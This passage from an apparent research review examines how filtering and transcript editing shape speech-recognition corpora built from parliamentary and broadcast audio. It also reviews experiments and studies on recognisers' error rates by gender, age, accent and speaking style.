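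| Ukraine | 1,288 | 1,191 | 92% | below 18.4% |

A weak recogniser probably explains much of the loss in Malta. Pfisterer and colleagues used a version of Whisper fine-tuned on Maltese for the matching, and still kept only 19% of the hours. Weak recognition is a poor explanation for the loss of half or more of the hours in France and the United Kingdom, because Whisper handles French and English comparatively well. Latvian and Slovene have almost the same WER, yet the matching kept far more of the audio from Slovenia than from Latvia. Heavier editing in some parliaments could explain these differences, but so could recordings with no matching text, and the published figures do not separate the two.

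Asonitis and colleagues came closer to isolating the recogniser's effect. They matched the audio to the official text, fine-tuned the recogniser on the segments that passed, and then matched the same audio and text again, so only the recogniser had changed. In nine languages, the second pass increased the hours of matched audio by between 19.5% (Flemish) and 201.1% (Burmese), with Khmer and Lao also more than doubling. Much of the speech missing after the first pass in these languages therefore had usable text. The first pass lost the most speech in the languages where more data was most needed, because the recogniser was least accurate in them.

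A third pass added only 4.3% on average, compared with 95.4% for the second. The segments still missing may nevertheless have usable text, because the recogniser had trained only on segments that had already passed and so had little chance to learn from speakers whose segments kept failing. The gain from the second pass may also include some unwanted matches. A recogniser fine-tuned on official text could start outputting "me menemme" when a member says "me mennään". The CER would fall and the segment would pass, although its transcript was no more accurate than before.

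### Whose speech the filter removes

Edits and recognition errors count towards the same limit, which could put some speakers at a disadvantage. For example, transcribers might change 8% of the characters in each of two parliament members' speeches. The recogniser used to build the corpus might get 6% of one member's characters wrong and 14% of the other's, perhaps because the second has a regional accent. If the differences simply add up, their segments have CERs of 14% and 22%, so a 20% limit excludes the second member's speech. A recogniser trained on that corpus then learns from less speech with that accent, and if researchers use it to build the next corpus, the same loss can happen again.

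*Connecting the Dots* (2026) reports that recognisers still perform worse on minority varieties of English than on standard ones. To exclude recordings that did not match their reference text, the researchers removed an utterance only if every recogniser they tested had a word error rate above 100% on it. This is more careful than relying on a single recogniser, because one recogniser's weakness with an accent would not be enough to exclude a speaker.

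No published study appears to have measured whether filtering removes more speech from women, younger members or speakers of particular dialects. Ljubešić and colleagues suggest looking for biases introduced by their own matching and filtering in future work. Stankov and colleagues report that 588 of their 590 speakers still had some matched speech, but that count would include a member who lost nine-tenths of their speech.

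Researchers could use existing data to measure which groups lose the most speech to filtering. The ParlaSpeech corpora come from official records that give each speaker's gender and year of birth, so researchers could compare each group's share of the words before and after filtering. The comparison would not show whether editing or misrecognition caused the loss. Differences by dialect would be harder to measure because few parliaments note their speakers' dialects.

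### The hesitations that survive

Filtered parliamentary recordings can still contain many filled pauses, such as "um" and "uh", which are the most common disfluency. In *Identifying Filled Pauses in Speech Across South and West Slavic Languages*, Ljubešić, Porupski and Rupnik (2025) trained a detector to find them directly in the audio. Ljubešić and colleagues used such a detector on the filtered recordings of ParlaSpeech 3.0 and found 799,574 filled pauses alongside 48.4 million words, or about one for every 60 words. Their 2024 statement that filtering "removes all the content where transcribers were performing stronger edits", which gave disagreements and disfluencies as examples, is therefore too strong for filled pauses.

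The rate of filled pauses varies between parliaments. Porupski, Dropuljić and Ljubešić (2026), in *Umm... With Transformers?*, examined 3,889 hours of parliamentary recordings and found 1.38 filled pauses a minute in Serbian, 1.82 in Croatian, 2.91 in Czech and 3.47 in Polish. In Quartz's *A linguist explains why it’s okay to say “um” and “uh”*, the linguist Mark Liberman estimates the rate in spoken English at one in 60 words, or two to three a minute. The Czech rate is within that range, the Polish rate is slightly above it, and the Serbian and Croatian rates are somewhat below it.

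Liberman's figure covers spoken English in general, not just dialogue. For dialogue, Porupski and colleagues cite a study of English speakers working on a task together, in which women used 2.07 fillers per 100 words and men 3.04. The ParlaSpeech totals work out to 1.1 per 100 words in Serbian, 1.3 in Croatian, 2.3 in Czech and 2.6 in Polish. The English and Slavic rates are only roughly comparable, because the English count includes fillers other than "um" and "uh", and Slavic languages use fewer words to say the same thing.

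Filled pauses are a poor measure of how informal speech is, even when compared perfectly. Porupski and colleagues also cite research on Slovene in which filled pauses were more common in public speech than in private, a difference the researchers attributed to time pressure and stress. The filter is more likely to remove colloquial grammar, abandoned sentences and people talking over each other, but nobody seems to have counted those before and after filtering. In *Opinionated, Hesitant and Stressed*, Porupski and Ljubešić (2026) list repetitions and repairs as features still to study, and they have not yet separated scripted speeches from improvised replies.

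After adjusting for age, speech rate and several other factors, Porupski and colleagues found that men used about 47% fewer filled pauses than women in the Croatian parliament and about 59% fewer in the Serbian parliament. They found no reliable difference in the Czech and Polish parliaments. Across all four, the rate fell by about 14% with each decade of age. If hesitant passages fail the filter more often, women in the Croatian and Serbian parliaments and younger members generally would lose more of their speech. But these rates come only from audio that passed the filter, so they cannot show whether that happened.

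### What a recogniser learns from edited text

The filled pauses that remain in the audio are mostly missing from the transcripts. A network learns to reproduce its training transcripts, accurate or not, so it learns to print nothing for an "um" that the text leaves out. If the training data often pairs the spoken Finnish "me mennään" with the written "me menemme", the network learns to replace the colloquial form with the standard one.

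Some developers accept training transcripts that are not word for word. Solberg, Beauguitte and colleagues (2023), in *A Large Norwegian Dataset for Weak Supervision ASR*, matched more than 5,000 hours of Norwegian parliamentary speech to the official proceedings. They argue that systems like Whisper have made it possible to train on such text. A tidied transcript may be just what readers want for minutes or captions, but it is less suitable for a linguist studying hesitation or a court that needs a witness's exact words.

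Editing also affects scoring, because a test set cut from the same corpus contains the same edits as the training data. A recogniser therefore scores better if it leaves out the words that the editors removed. Suppose a member says "we we will um vote on the bill today" and the official record has "we will vote on the bill today". A recogniser that has learned to leave out repetitions and fillers will output the official version. Its WER is 0% against the record but 22.2% against the nine words spoken (counting "um"), because it deleted two of them.

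The Flemish study *Refining Transcripts With TV Subtitles* gives the recogniser each subtitle as a hint about the content, rather than as text it must reproduce. This allows the method to use edited subtitles for speech that a strict filter would discard.

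## Experiments that change the share of women in the training data

Existing corpora differ in language, recording conditions and speakers as well as gender mix, so comparing a French recogniser with a Finnish one cannot isolate the effect of women's share of the training data. Researchers can isolate this effect better by training several recognisers on sets that differ mainly in that share. In these experiments, leaving out one gender clearly harmed recognisers trained from scratch, but moving from a moderate imbalance to an even split had small and inconsistent effects.

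### How a low average hides a high error rate

Training minimises the average loss over all the data. If the speakers fall into groups, that average is

L = Σ p(g) × L(g),

where p(g) is group g's share of the data and L(g) is the average loss on its speech. Suppose, with word error rate (WER) standing in for loss, that one group supplies 90% of the speech and has a WER of 8%, while another supplies 10% and has a WER of 28%. The average is 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 28 = 10%, which looks respectable. Cutting the larger group's WER by one point lowers the average by 0.9 points. The smaller group's WER would have to fall by nine points to have the same effect, so when a change to the network helps one group and hurts the other, training usually favours the larger one.

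*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "representation disparity" for a model that does well on average but badly for a small group, and its opening example is speech recognisers. The paper also gives a simple example in which the model is a single number, θ. Everyone in one group has the value 1, everyone in the other has the value −1, and the loss is the squared distance between θ and a person's value. When the groups are the same size, the θ that minimises average loss is 0, and both groups have a loss of 1. If the first group's share falls to 10%, the best θ moves to −0.8. The small group's loss rises to 1.8² = 3.24 and the large group's falls to 0.2² = 0.04. The average loss falls from 1 to 0.36, even though the small group is much worse off.

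A small share does harm when the groups' speech differs in ways that affect recognition and the model is too limited to fit both. In the example, if both groups had the same value, one θ would fit everyone whatever the shares. If the model could distinguish the groups and use a separate θ for each, it would have zero loss on both, even with a 10% share.

Too little data can have the same effect as too small a model. Rolf and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe a group's loss with three terms:

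L(g) ≈ a × n(g)^(−r) + b × n^(−s) + c.

Here n(g) is the amount of data from the group and n is the amount from everyone. The first term shrinks only when the group's own data is added, the second shrinks when anyone's is, and c is the error that more data cannot remove. The constants differ between groups. If the first term is large, a group needs more of its own speech. If the second dominates, other people's speech will do almost as well, and if c dominates, more speech from anyone will help little. The group's share of the data affects the error only through n(g), so 10% of a 10,000-hour corpus (1,000 hours) gives a group more of its own speech than half of a 1,000-hour corpus (500 hours).

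These constants are hard to measure. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports that such curves changed a lot with small changes in the data, and fits straight lines instead. The researchers fine-tuned image and text classifiers, but no speech models, on sets in which a group's share ran from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its fine-tuning data included none from that source. The researchers propose that a group's share matters when the pre-trained model already represents the groups very differently.

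Women's and men's voices differ mainly in pitch and in formants, which shift with the length of the vocal tract. *No Pitch Left Behind* (Fucci, Gaido and colleagues, 2023) used average pitches of 250 Hz for women and 140 Hz for men to imitate typical voices. Individual voices overlap, though, so training data with many men will include some fairly high voices. Groups can also differ in vocabulary and speaking rate, but these differences probably matter more between children and adults than between women and men reading the same kind of book.

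### Audiobooks with 30%, 50% and 70% women

Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021) ran the most direct test in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*. They made three training sets from LibriSpeech, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the recordings. Each set had 3,816 recordings, or about 670 hours if they were of average length for the corpus. They trained an end-to-end recogniser from scratch on each set and tested it on 87 recordings by 40 other readers.

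Women had a higher WER than men with every training set, but the gap narrowed from 2.6 percentage points with the 30% set to 1.9 with the 50% set and 1.3 with the 70% set. The overall WERs were 9.7%, 10.2% and 9.0%, and did not differ significantly. The gender gap was significant only with the 30% set, at the researchers' strict 1% level. They tested whether each gap differed from zero, but not whether the gaps differed from one another, so this is weaker evidence that the gap narrowed than it may seem.

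Men's WER did not fall consistently as their share of the recordings rose. It was 8.3% both when they supplied 30% of the recordings and when they supplied 70%.

The choice of readers in the training set affected accuracy at least as much as the gender ratio did. Garnerin and colleagues made two more sets with equal numbers of recordings by women and men, each with a different random selection of readers. The overall WERs were 9.3% and 7.7%, compared with 10.2% for the first balanced set. This 2.5-point spread among the balanced sets is about twice the spread among the sets with different ratios. Across the three balanced selections of readers, women's WER was 1.5 to 2.1 points higher than men's. The 1.3-point gap in the 70% set is only just below that range.

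The effect was much clearer when one gender was missing from the training data. A recogniser trained only on men had a WER of 14.7% for women and 9.1% for men. One trained only on women had error rates of 10.9% for women and 12.7% for men, and this smaller difference was not significant. Each single-gender training set had 2,671 recordings, so these error rates are not directly comparable with those from the larger mixed sets.

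The difference in size does, however, help separate the effect of a group's share from that of its amount of speech. The women-only set and the 70% set contain the same 2,671 recordings by women, all that LibriSpeech's training data has. The 70% set adds 1,145 recordings by men, which lowers women's share, but women's WER is also lower, at 9.6% instead of 10.9%. Men's WER also fell, from 9.1% to 8.3%, when the training set had 1,145 recordings by women alongside 2,671 by men. Each figure comes from one training run, and a difference of about a point could be chance. But both results are what one would expect if much of what a recogniser learns from one gender carries over to the other.

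### Fine-tuning a recogniser that already knows both

Developers now usually start from a recogniser such as Whisper, which is already trained on speech from both women and men. For *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, researchers at the University of Sheffield fine-tuned a small version of Whisper on eleven mixtures of 2,671 LibriSpeech recordings each, raising the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. They tested the resulting models on LibriSpeech's harder test set, which has 17 women and 16 men. The table compares results at the shares of women that both LibriSpeech experiments covered.

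| Women's share of training recordings | Garnerin and colleagues, trained from scratch: WER for women; men | *Exploring Gender Disparities*, fine-tuned Whisper: WER for women; men |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7%; 9.1% | 8.5%; 8.4% |
| 30% | 10.9%; 8.3% | 9.2%; 10.0% |
| 50% | 11.0%; 9.1% | 8.5%; 8.9% |
| 70% | 9.6%; 8.3% | 7.5%; 7.7% |
| 100% | 10.9%; 12.7% | 7.6%; 9.5% |

With no women in the training data (first row), the model trained from scratch had a WER 5.6 points higher for women than for men, while the fine-tuned Whisper model had almost the same WER for both. Fine-tuning on men's recordings even lowered Whisper's WER for women from 11.7% to 8.5%, presumably because it adapted the model to the style of audiobooks and their transcripts.

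The Sheffield researchers conclude that more women in the training data generally means fewer errors on women's speech, and that 60% to 70% women is the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Their figures don't support either conclusion well. A straight line fitted to women's eleven WERs is almost flat. Women's WER was 9.1% with 60% women, 7.5% with 70% and 9.6% with 80%, and men's rose and fell in much the same way. The researchers report only one run per mixture, so these jumps are more likely to come from the particular recordings in each set than from the gradual change in the gender ratio. Men also had the higher WER in nine of the eleven mixtures, including the one with only 10% women.

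ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and two colleagues, all at Sheffield, later tested balancing on other kinds of speech in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn't a One-Size-Fits-All* (2025). They fine-tuned the same small Whisper on Fair-Speech, the corpus of spoken commands, using either the whole training set or a gender-balanced part of it. On EdAcc, a corpus of video calls between friends speaking English in many accents, Whisper's WER before fine-tuning was 29.1% for women and 31.3% for men. Fine-tuning on the whole set raised it to 39.1% and 40.8%, while fine-tuning on the balanced part lowered it to 26.3% and 29.1%.

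Balancing probably explains little of that difference. Women already supplied 54% of the utterances in the full training set, so an even split changed their share by only about four points. The learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's weights, was a hundred times higher in the ordinary fine-tuning. A high learning rate can overwrite much of what a network learned earlier, which would explain why accuracy on other kinds of speech fell so sharply. The gap on EdAcc grew from 2.2 points before balanced fine-tuning to 2.8 afterwards. On Fair-Speech itself, ordinary fine-tuning reduced the gap from 8.2 points to 3.2, while balanced fine-tuning reduced it only to 4.4.

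Small gender gaps may also depend on how researchers score the output. Before fine-tuning, Whisper small had WERs of 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men in the first Sheffield paper. In the second, on the same LibriSpeech test set, it had 7.3% for women and 7.9% for men. The later paper describes standardising spelling and punctuation before scoring and the earlier one does not, which may account for part of the difference. Since the gap changed direction without a change in training data, a difference of about one percentage point between training mixtures is weak evidence for an ideal gender ratio.

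### Changing the mix in pre-training

Researchers can also vary the share of women in the untranscribed audio used for pre-training. In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) made 100-hour sets from LibriSpeech with 0%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 90% or 100% women, and drew three random versions of each. They pre-trained two types of network on these sets and tested them on five tasks, which included identifying phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) but not full transcription.

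Training sets balanced by gender generally gave the best results, and single-gender sets usually gave the worst. Sets with only 10% to 20% of their speech from one gender often matched or beat the balanced sets. In phoneme recognition with one of the two networks, each gender's results worsened quickly as its share approached zero, and including 10% to 20% women's speech closed the gap. Results for the other network varied a good deal between random versions of the same mixture.

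Meng and colleagues also varied the speaking rate and vocabulary of the pre-training data. Phoneme error rates after pre-training on the fastest 100 hours were within a percentage point of those after pre-training on the slowest. Using sentences with rare words instead of common ones made an equally small difference. Playing the recordings at double speed raised error rates from about 50% to 65%. The natural differences within audiobooks may be too small to matter. The double-speed recordings are artificial, but they suggest that a larger mismatch in speaking rate, such as one between careful reading and hurried conversation, could reduce accuracy more.

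In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems*, Zanon Boito, Besacier and colleagues (2022) pre-trained networks on about 1,000 hours of French speech from only women or only men and compared them with networks pre-trained on more balanced data. When they fine-tuned the whole network for recognition, single-gender pre-training gave worse overall results. When they froze the network and fed its output to a separate recogniser, more balanced pre-training did not always give the best results. In both cases, the relative gap between women and men varied little with the pre-training mix.

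This comparison is less controlled than the LibriSpeech experiments. The balanced 1,000-hour network had 200,000 training updates, compared with 125,000 for the single-gender ones, and it seems to have been trained only on audiobooks. Some of its advantage could come from the longer training. The test set had only ten speakers, so one unusual voice could create or hide a gender gap.

### Simulated women's voices

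Replacing men's recordings with women's also changes the accents, microphones and texts in the training data. Fucci and colleagues avoided this by altering the voices in existing recordings. They trained recognisers from scratch on 504 hours of TED talks, in which men spoke about 70% of the segments. During training, they shifted the pitch and formants of some segments towards the other gender's typical range without changing the words or timing.

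In one version, the software converted enough segments to give equal shares of women's and men's voices. In another, it altered the pitch of half the segments at random, sometimes keeping it within the range of the speaker's own gender, which gave about 40% women's voices and more variety. Compared with ordinary training, the random version reduced errors on women's speech by 9.9% on one test set and 7.1% on another. When all pitch changes stayed within the range of the speaker's own gender, the reductions were 0.6% and 4.5% respectively, so the simulated change of gender seems to matter.

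On the second test set, the random version gave lower WERs for both women and men than the evenly split version. Ordinary training gave WERs of 8.7% for women and 6.6% for men. The random version lowered women's WER to 8.1% and left men's unchanged. The evenly split version narrowed the gap slightly more, but it lowered women's WER only to 8.4% and raised men's to 7.0%. On the first test set, women already had the lower WER with ordinary training (8.5% against 10.8%), despite their 30% share of the training data. Fucci and colleagues suspect that this was because more of the men had non-native accents.

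### Age, accent and the number of speakers

Newer experiments vary other traits. In *Identifying and typifying demographic unfairness in phoneme-level embeddings*, Herron, Rossato and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify phonemes from the internal representations of each of six speech networks. They trained it on either one group or an even mix of groups, always with the same total number of speakers. The recordings were voice commands from 951 people.

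When the classifier was trained on an even mix, its accuracy for women and men differed by less than 1%, while its accuracy for adults was 2.7% to 4.2% higher than for children. It was nearly always most accurate for the same groups, whichever groups it was trained on. Training only on children did not improve accuracy even for children. Training on one accent group sometimes gave that group a small advantage.

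Herron and colleagues explain this by distinguishing two kinds of error. A network may consistently place one group's version of a sound in a different position from another group's, in which case training on that group should help. It may also scatter a group's sounds widely around the right position, and adding equally scattered examples doesn't make those sounds easier to tell apart. The researchers found more scatter for children, which fits the result. However, they trained only the classifier on the different groups and kept the networks beneath it fixed, so the experiment cannot show whether more children's speech in pre-training would help.

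Some of these differences may not come from the training mix. Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, found higher error rates for non-native than for native English speakers even with a network pre-trained only on French. The gaps appeared in the networks' first layers, and fine-tuning barely changed them. However, the small decoder that turned the networks' output into English text was trained on English recordings, which may have contributed to the gaps.

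The number of speakers can matter more than how much each one says. In *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a multilingual network on American audiobook readers and tested it on non-native speakers of English. With five hours of training speech in total, the character error rate (CER) was 17.3% for five readers and 15.7% for fifteen. With a single reader, the CER stayed around 20% even as the recordings grew to 40 hours. This is discouraging for languages such as Dutch, where LibriVox has thousands of hours from 91 readers.

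Replacing up to four of twenty American readers with British, Irish, Canadian or New Zealand readers brought little benefit. But none of the replacements had the non-native accents in the test, so this result does not show whether adding an accent helps people who speak with it.

Training on a group's own recordings can greatly reduce errors when its speech is very distinctive. *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (2025) reports considerably lower error rates after researchers added speech from people with a cleft lip or palate. Even with the best mixture of training data, the WER was 36.2% for women with the condition and 10.0% for women without it.

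### Why an even split is not enough

The experiments support including both genders in the training data, but they give little reason to expect that equal shares will produce equal error rates. Women still did worse in all three of Garnerin and colleagues' balanced sets, while men did slightly worse after balanced fine-tuning of Whisper. The number of hours may matter more. Women's 30% share in the LibriSpeech experiment was about 200 hours, roughly nine times the amount of women's speech in the French broadcast corpora. A ratio that does little harm in LibriSpeech could do more harm in a much smaller corpus.

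Giving a disadvantaged group more weight in the average loss does not reliably substitute for more of its speech. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed a method that puts extra weight on the examples with the highest loss, without using group labels. *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning* (2025) tested this kind of training on the accented conversations in EdAcc. With a large version of Whisper, the average WER across accents was 33.3%, compared with 26.7% for ordinary fine-tuning, and the gap between the best and worst accents was also larger. A combination of several methods had a lower average WER, 24.1%.

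Gender is also a crude way to group voices. All the experiments on gender used two categories, and a measured gap can come from other traits that differ between the women and men in a test. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* compared women and men who were alike in every other recorded trait, and the apparent gender gap narrowed. Women had much higher error rates than men in some of the matched groups and much lower rates in others.

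In the experiments that varied women's share of the training data, nearly all the training sets contained recordings of people reading books aloud. TED talks are livelier, but speakers usually prepare them and nobody interrupts. None of the experiments varied women's share in recordings of conversations, where women and men may differ in how often they hesitate, speak at the same time as someone else or change what they are saying partway through, as well as in how their voices sound.

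## Error rates by gender, age and role in recognisers trained on broadcast and parliamentary speech

The experiments that varied women's share of the training data mostly used recordings of books read aloud. To see how well recognisers trained on news or parliamentary debates work for the people in those recordings, researchers compare error rates between groups of speakers. Two such studies seem to contradict each other. A recogniser trained on French broadcasts made more errors on women's speech than on men's, while one trained on Finnish parliamentary debates made fewer.

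The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the French recogniser had trouble with women's speech mainly in unscripted programmes and among people who spoke only briefly. Both recognisers use the older design, with separate acoustic and language models, and their error rates are much higher than those of current systems.

### French radio and television

For their 2019 study, Garnerin and colleagues trained a recogniser on about 100 hours of French broadcasts, all prepared speech and mostly news, in which women had 23% of the speaking time. They tested it on about 70 hours from twelve programmes, with 1,268 speakers. About 56 of those hours were prepared speech, and the other 14 were spontaneous speech from debates and entertainment shows. Only one of the twelve programmes, *RFI Infos*, was also in the training data, where it supplied under two hours.

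The researchers calculated a word error rate (WER) for each speaker in each episode and averaged them, so a guest who said one sentence counted as much as a presenter who talked for half an hour. The average was 42.9% for women and 34.3% for men. The medians were lower and closer together, at 29% for women and 25% for men, so some very badly recognised speakers raised both averages, especially the women's.

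Garnerin and colleagues also compared frequent speakers, whom they call "Anchors", with occasional speakers, who each had less than 1% of both the speaking turns and the speaking time in a programme. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least this large if women and men did not really differ. The researchers counted a difference as significant only if p was below 0.001.

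| Part of the test | Average WER: women; men | Median WER: women; men | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All speakers | 42.9%; 34.3% | 29%; 25% | below 0.001 |
| Frequent speakers | not reported | 21%; 21% | 0.173 |
| Occasional speakers | 49.0%; 38.6% | 39%; 29% | below 0.001 |
| Prepared speech | not reported | 18%; 21% | 0.005 |
| Spontaneous speech | 61.3%; 46.5% | 61%; 37% | below 0.001 |

On prepared speech, women had the lower median error rate. Garnerin and colleagues treat the two groups as equal because the difference does not meet their strict significance threshold, but at the more common threshold of 0.05 it would count as an advantage for women. The overall gap therefore seems to come mainly from the spontaneous programmes, which made up only a fifth of the test data.

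Women's average WER was lower than men's on *La Place du Village* but higher on *Un Temps de Pauchon* and *Le Masque et la Plume*, although the researchers class all three programmes as spontaneous. Each programme contributed between one and a half and four hours, so a few guests or one bad telephone line could have determined the result.

Role and style also overlap, since most of the frequent speakers are professionals who prepare what they say. The study compares women with men within each role and within each style, but not within combinations of the two. It therefore doesn't show whether the recogniser made more errors on women who spoke briefly in news bulletins than on men who did the same.

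### Adapting to each speaker

Garnerin and colleagues suggest that the gap arose from speaker adaptation, a step in which the recogniser adjusts to each voice before producing its final transcript. Their recogniser used a common method that applies a correction to each frame of audio:

x′ = Ax + b

Here x is the list of numbers describing the frame. The software makes a rough transcript of what the person said, then chooses the A and b that make the corrected frames best fit the acoustic model. The correction becomes more reliable as the person says more.

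Men supplied three-quarters of the training speech, so the acoustic model may have fitted women's voices less well at the start, and women would then have needed a larger correction. Frequent speakers said enough for the software to estimate that correction well, but occasional speakers did not. Among occasional speakers, women may also have given the software less speech to work with, since in the training recordings they averaged just under a minute each, compared with about a minute and a half for men.

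On this account, adaptation was enough for prepared speech because such speech resembled the training data. Spontaneous speech also differed from the training data in style, and adaptation could not make up for both differences.

The researchers present this as a hypothesis and propose testing it by scoring the same recordings without speaker adaptation. If they are right, the recogniser should then make more errors on women's speech than on men's, even among frequent speakers and in the news. The Finnish study provides some indirect evidence, because its recogniser did not use the usual form of speaker adaptation.

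### The Finnish parliament

The official test sets for the Finnish parliamentary corpus have only about five hours of speech each, too little to compare groups of speakers. Virkkunen and colleagues therefore made a much larger test set. They picked speakers at random until they had 40,000 clips, or roughly 100 hours, for training. They then tested the recogniser on most of the remaining 3,000 hours, with no speaker in both sets. The overall word error rate was 23.3%.

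Women had lower error rates than men in all three age groups and at both levels of education. The researchers plot each group's results but do not state the averages in the text, so the size of the gap is hard to compare with the French one.

Women were a minority in the training data, but their exact share is unclear. Virkkunen and colleagues report that women produced 22% of the utterances in the 100-hour set, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that the set had "slightly less" speech from women than the full corpus, where women's share was 40%.

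If the 22% figure is right and women's clips were of average length, the recogniser learned from about 22 hours of women's speech, compared with 22.5 hours for the French one. The two training sets were the same size, so neither women's share nor the number of hours could then explain why the studies had opposite results.

The Finnish result also casts some doubt on the adaptation hypothesis. Virkkunen and colleagues left out i-vectors, compact descriptions of a speaker's voice that developers often give such networks to help them adapt. If adaptation kept women's error rates level with men's on prepared French speech, women should have had higher error rates than men in the Finnish parliament, where much of the speech is also prepared, but theirs were lower. The languages and recording conditions differ too much for this to refute the hypothesis, but it makes the proposed test without adaptation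 more worthwhile.

### Age, education, dialect and party

Error rates were lower for younger members of the Finnish parliament than for older ones. This may be partly because the 100 hours contained less speech from older members than the full corpus did. Hesitation is a less likely reason, because older members used fewer filled pauses in the four Slavic parliaments that Porupski and colleagues studied, though Finnish members may differ.

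Men with at least a master's degree had lower error rates than men without one, while women's error rates were similar with or without the degree.

Virkkunen and colleagues also fitted a regression to the average WERs of 433 speakers, to estimate the effect of each trait while holding the others constant. Gender, age group and education had statistically significant effects, but party and dialect did not. Together, the five traits explained only about 23% of the variation in WER between speakers.

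The result for dialect is weak evidence that dialect doesn't matter. The researchers assigned each member to one of five dialect groups by birthplace. Some members will have moved away as children, and others may speak closer to standard Finnish in the chamber than at home. The test is also weak evidence about party, since it divides 433 people among twelve categories, some of which must be small.

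### Errors in the reference transcript

Another weakness of the Finnish test is that its reference transcripts come from the edited parliamentary record, so a recogniser can be marked wrong for transcribing a member's exact words.

Transcript editing can create a gap in measured error rates between groups even if the recogniser is equally accurate for all of them. Suppose it gets 15% of each of two members' words wrong, and the transcribers have changed 4% of the first member's words and 10% of the second's. If the recogniser's errors and the transcribers' changes fall on different words, the word error rates (WERs) are 19% and 25%, a six-point difference due entirely to editing.

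Virkkunen and colleagues sorted over half of the recogniser's substitutions into types. In 4.9% of all substitutions, the recogniser replaced one function word, such as a conjunction, with another. After listening to a few samples, they concluded that many of these came from the transcribers' edits. The researchers did not compare the amount of editing between groups.

If transcribers edit men's speech more heavily than women's, women's lower error rate is partly due to transcripts that match their speech more closely, rather than to better recognition. Lighter editing could also explain some of the lower error rates for younger members and for men with a master's degree. The researchers corrected one test set by hand, but it has only 28 speakers. A hand-corrected sample with a few minutes from each of several hundred members would show how much of each gap comes from editing.

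### Earlier results in favour of women

*How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) reports that most studies of gender find higher error rates for women. The Finnish result is not the only exception. In *Do speech recognizers prefer female speakers?*, Adda-Decker and Lamel (2005) tested recognisers on 20 hours of American English and French speech from prepared broadcasts and spontaneous telephone calls. Women consistently had lower error rates than men, by 0.7% to 7% depending on the language and type of speech.

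To explain this, they used software to identify how speakers pronounced each word in about 4,000 hours of training speech. Women kept more consistently to the standard pronunciation, while a larger proportion of men's speech consisted of filled pauses and repetitions. According to Garnerin and colleagues, the 2005 study also suggests that more of the men in the broadcasts were not professional speakers, so their speech was less prepared.

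These differences in speech are plausible causes of the differences in errors, but the observations don't establish causation. *Which words are hard to recognize?* (Goldwater, Jurafsky and Manning, 2010) examined this more closely by analysing the errors of two leading recognisers of the time on 72 English telephone conversations between 144 people. Error rates were 19.8% for men and 16.7% for women with one recogniser, and 18.1% for men and 15.3% for women with the other.

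Some disfluencies made recognition harder. With the first recogniser, the error rate was 18.2% over all complete words but 32.2% for words just before a broken-off word. It was 28.4% for repeated words other than the last in the sequence, such as the first "we" in "we we will". Words next to "um" or "uh" did not have a higher error rate than average in this simple comparison.

The researchers then fitted a model of the probability p that a given word causes an error:

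log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a property of the word or its speaker, such as nearby disfluencies, the word's duration, its frequency in the language or the speaker's sex. The model also allowed for a different underlying error rate for each speaker. A coefficient b multiplies the odds of an error, p / (1 − p), by e to the power b.

With these properties in the model, sex no longer had a significant effect for the second recogniser. For the first, men's odds of an error were 1.2 times women's, and the p-value rose from below 0.0001 to 0.04. Goldwater and colleagues conclude that disfluency and duration account for much of the difference in error rates between women and men.

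Their figures for the first recogniser support this less well than they suggest. The raw error rates of 19.8% and 16.7% already correspond to an odds ratio of about 1.23, so accounting for disfluency and duration barely changed the gap. The p-value probably rose because the simple test treated tens of thousands of words as independent evidence, while the full model allowed for large differences between only 144 speakers. Disfluencies clearly cause errors, but it is less clear that they explain why men had more errors.

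In the Croatian and Serbian parliaments, women used more filled pauses than men. Porupski and colleagues note that earlier findings of more filled pauses among men come mostly from conversation, and suggest that the pattern depends on setting and culture. So even if men's more frequent hesitation explains women's lower error rates on the telephone, it may not explain lower error rates for women in parliament.

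### Newer recognisers on parliamentary speech

Current recognisers show only a small average gender gap on European Parliament speeches. In *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*, Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) tested a large version of Whisper and Meta's SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli recordings in eleven languages. Whisper's average WER was 13.6%, with women's rate 0.1 percentage points lower than men's. SeamlessM4T's average was 12.7%, with women's rate 0.3 points lower.

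These averages hide differences between languages. Error rates were lower for women in some languages and for men in others. The two recognisers had similar gaps between women and men in Hungarian, Spanish, French, Dutch, Czech and German. This suggests that the gaps come partly from the particular speakers and recordings in the test, though the recognisers may also have been trained on similar data.

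Attanasio and colleagues describe most of the gaps as statistically significant, but their test makes significance easy to reach. They drew 1,000 random samples from the same recordings and compared the average error rates across the samples. With so many samples, even a tiny gap that is unlikely to recur with new speakers can be significant. The size of the gaps and the agreement between recognisers are more informative than the significance tests.

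The researchers then checked whether pitch, loudness, speaking rate or vocabulary could explain the gaps in VoxPopuli and two collections of read speech. Women and men usually differed in these features, but the differences seldom predicted which group's speech was transcribed with more errors. On average, the acoustic features explained only 3% of the variation in error rates between individual sentences. The main exception was SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli, where pitch was strongly correlated with the gender gap across languages (−0.83). This correlation is worth investigating further, but it is based on eleven languages and the other tests showed no clear trend, so it doesn't yet explain the gap.

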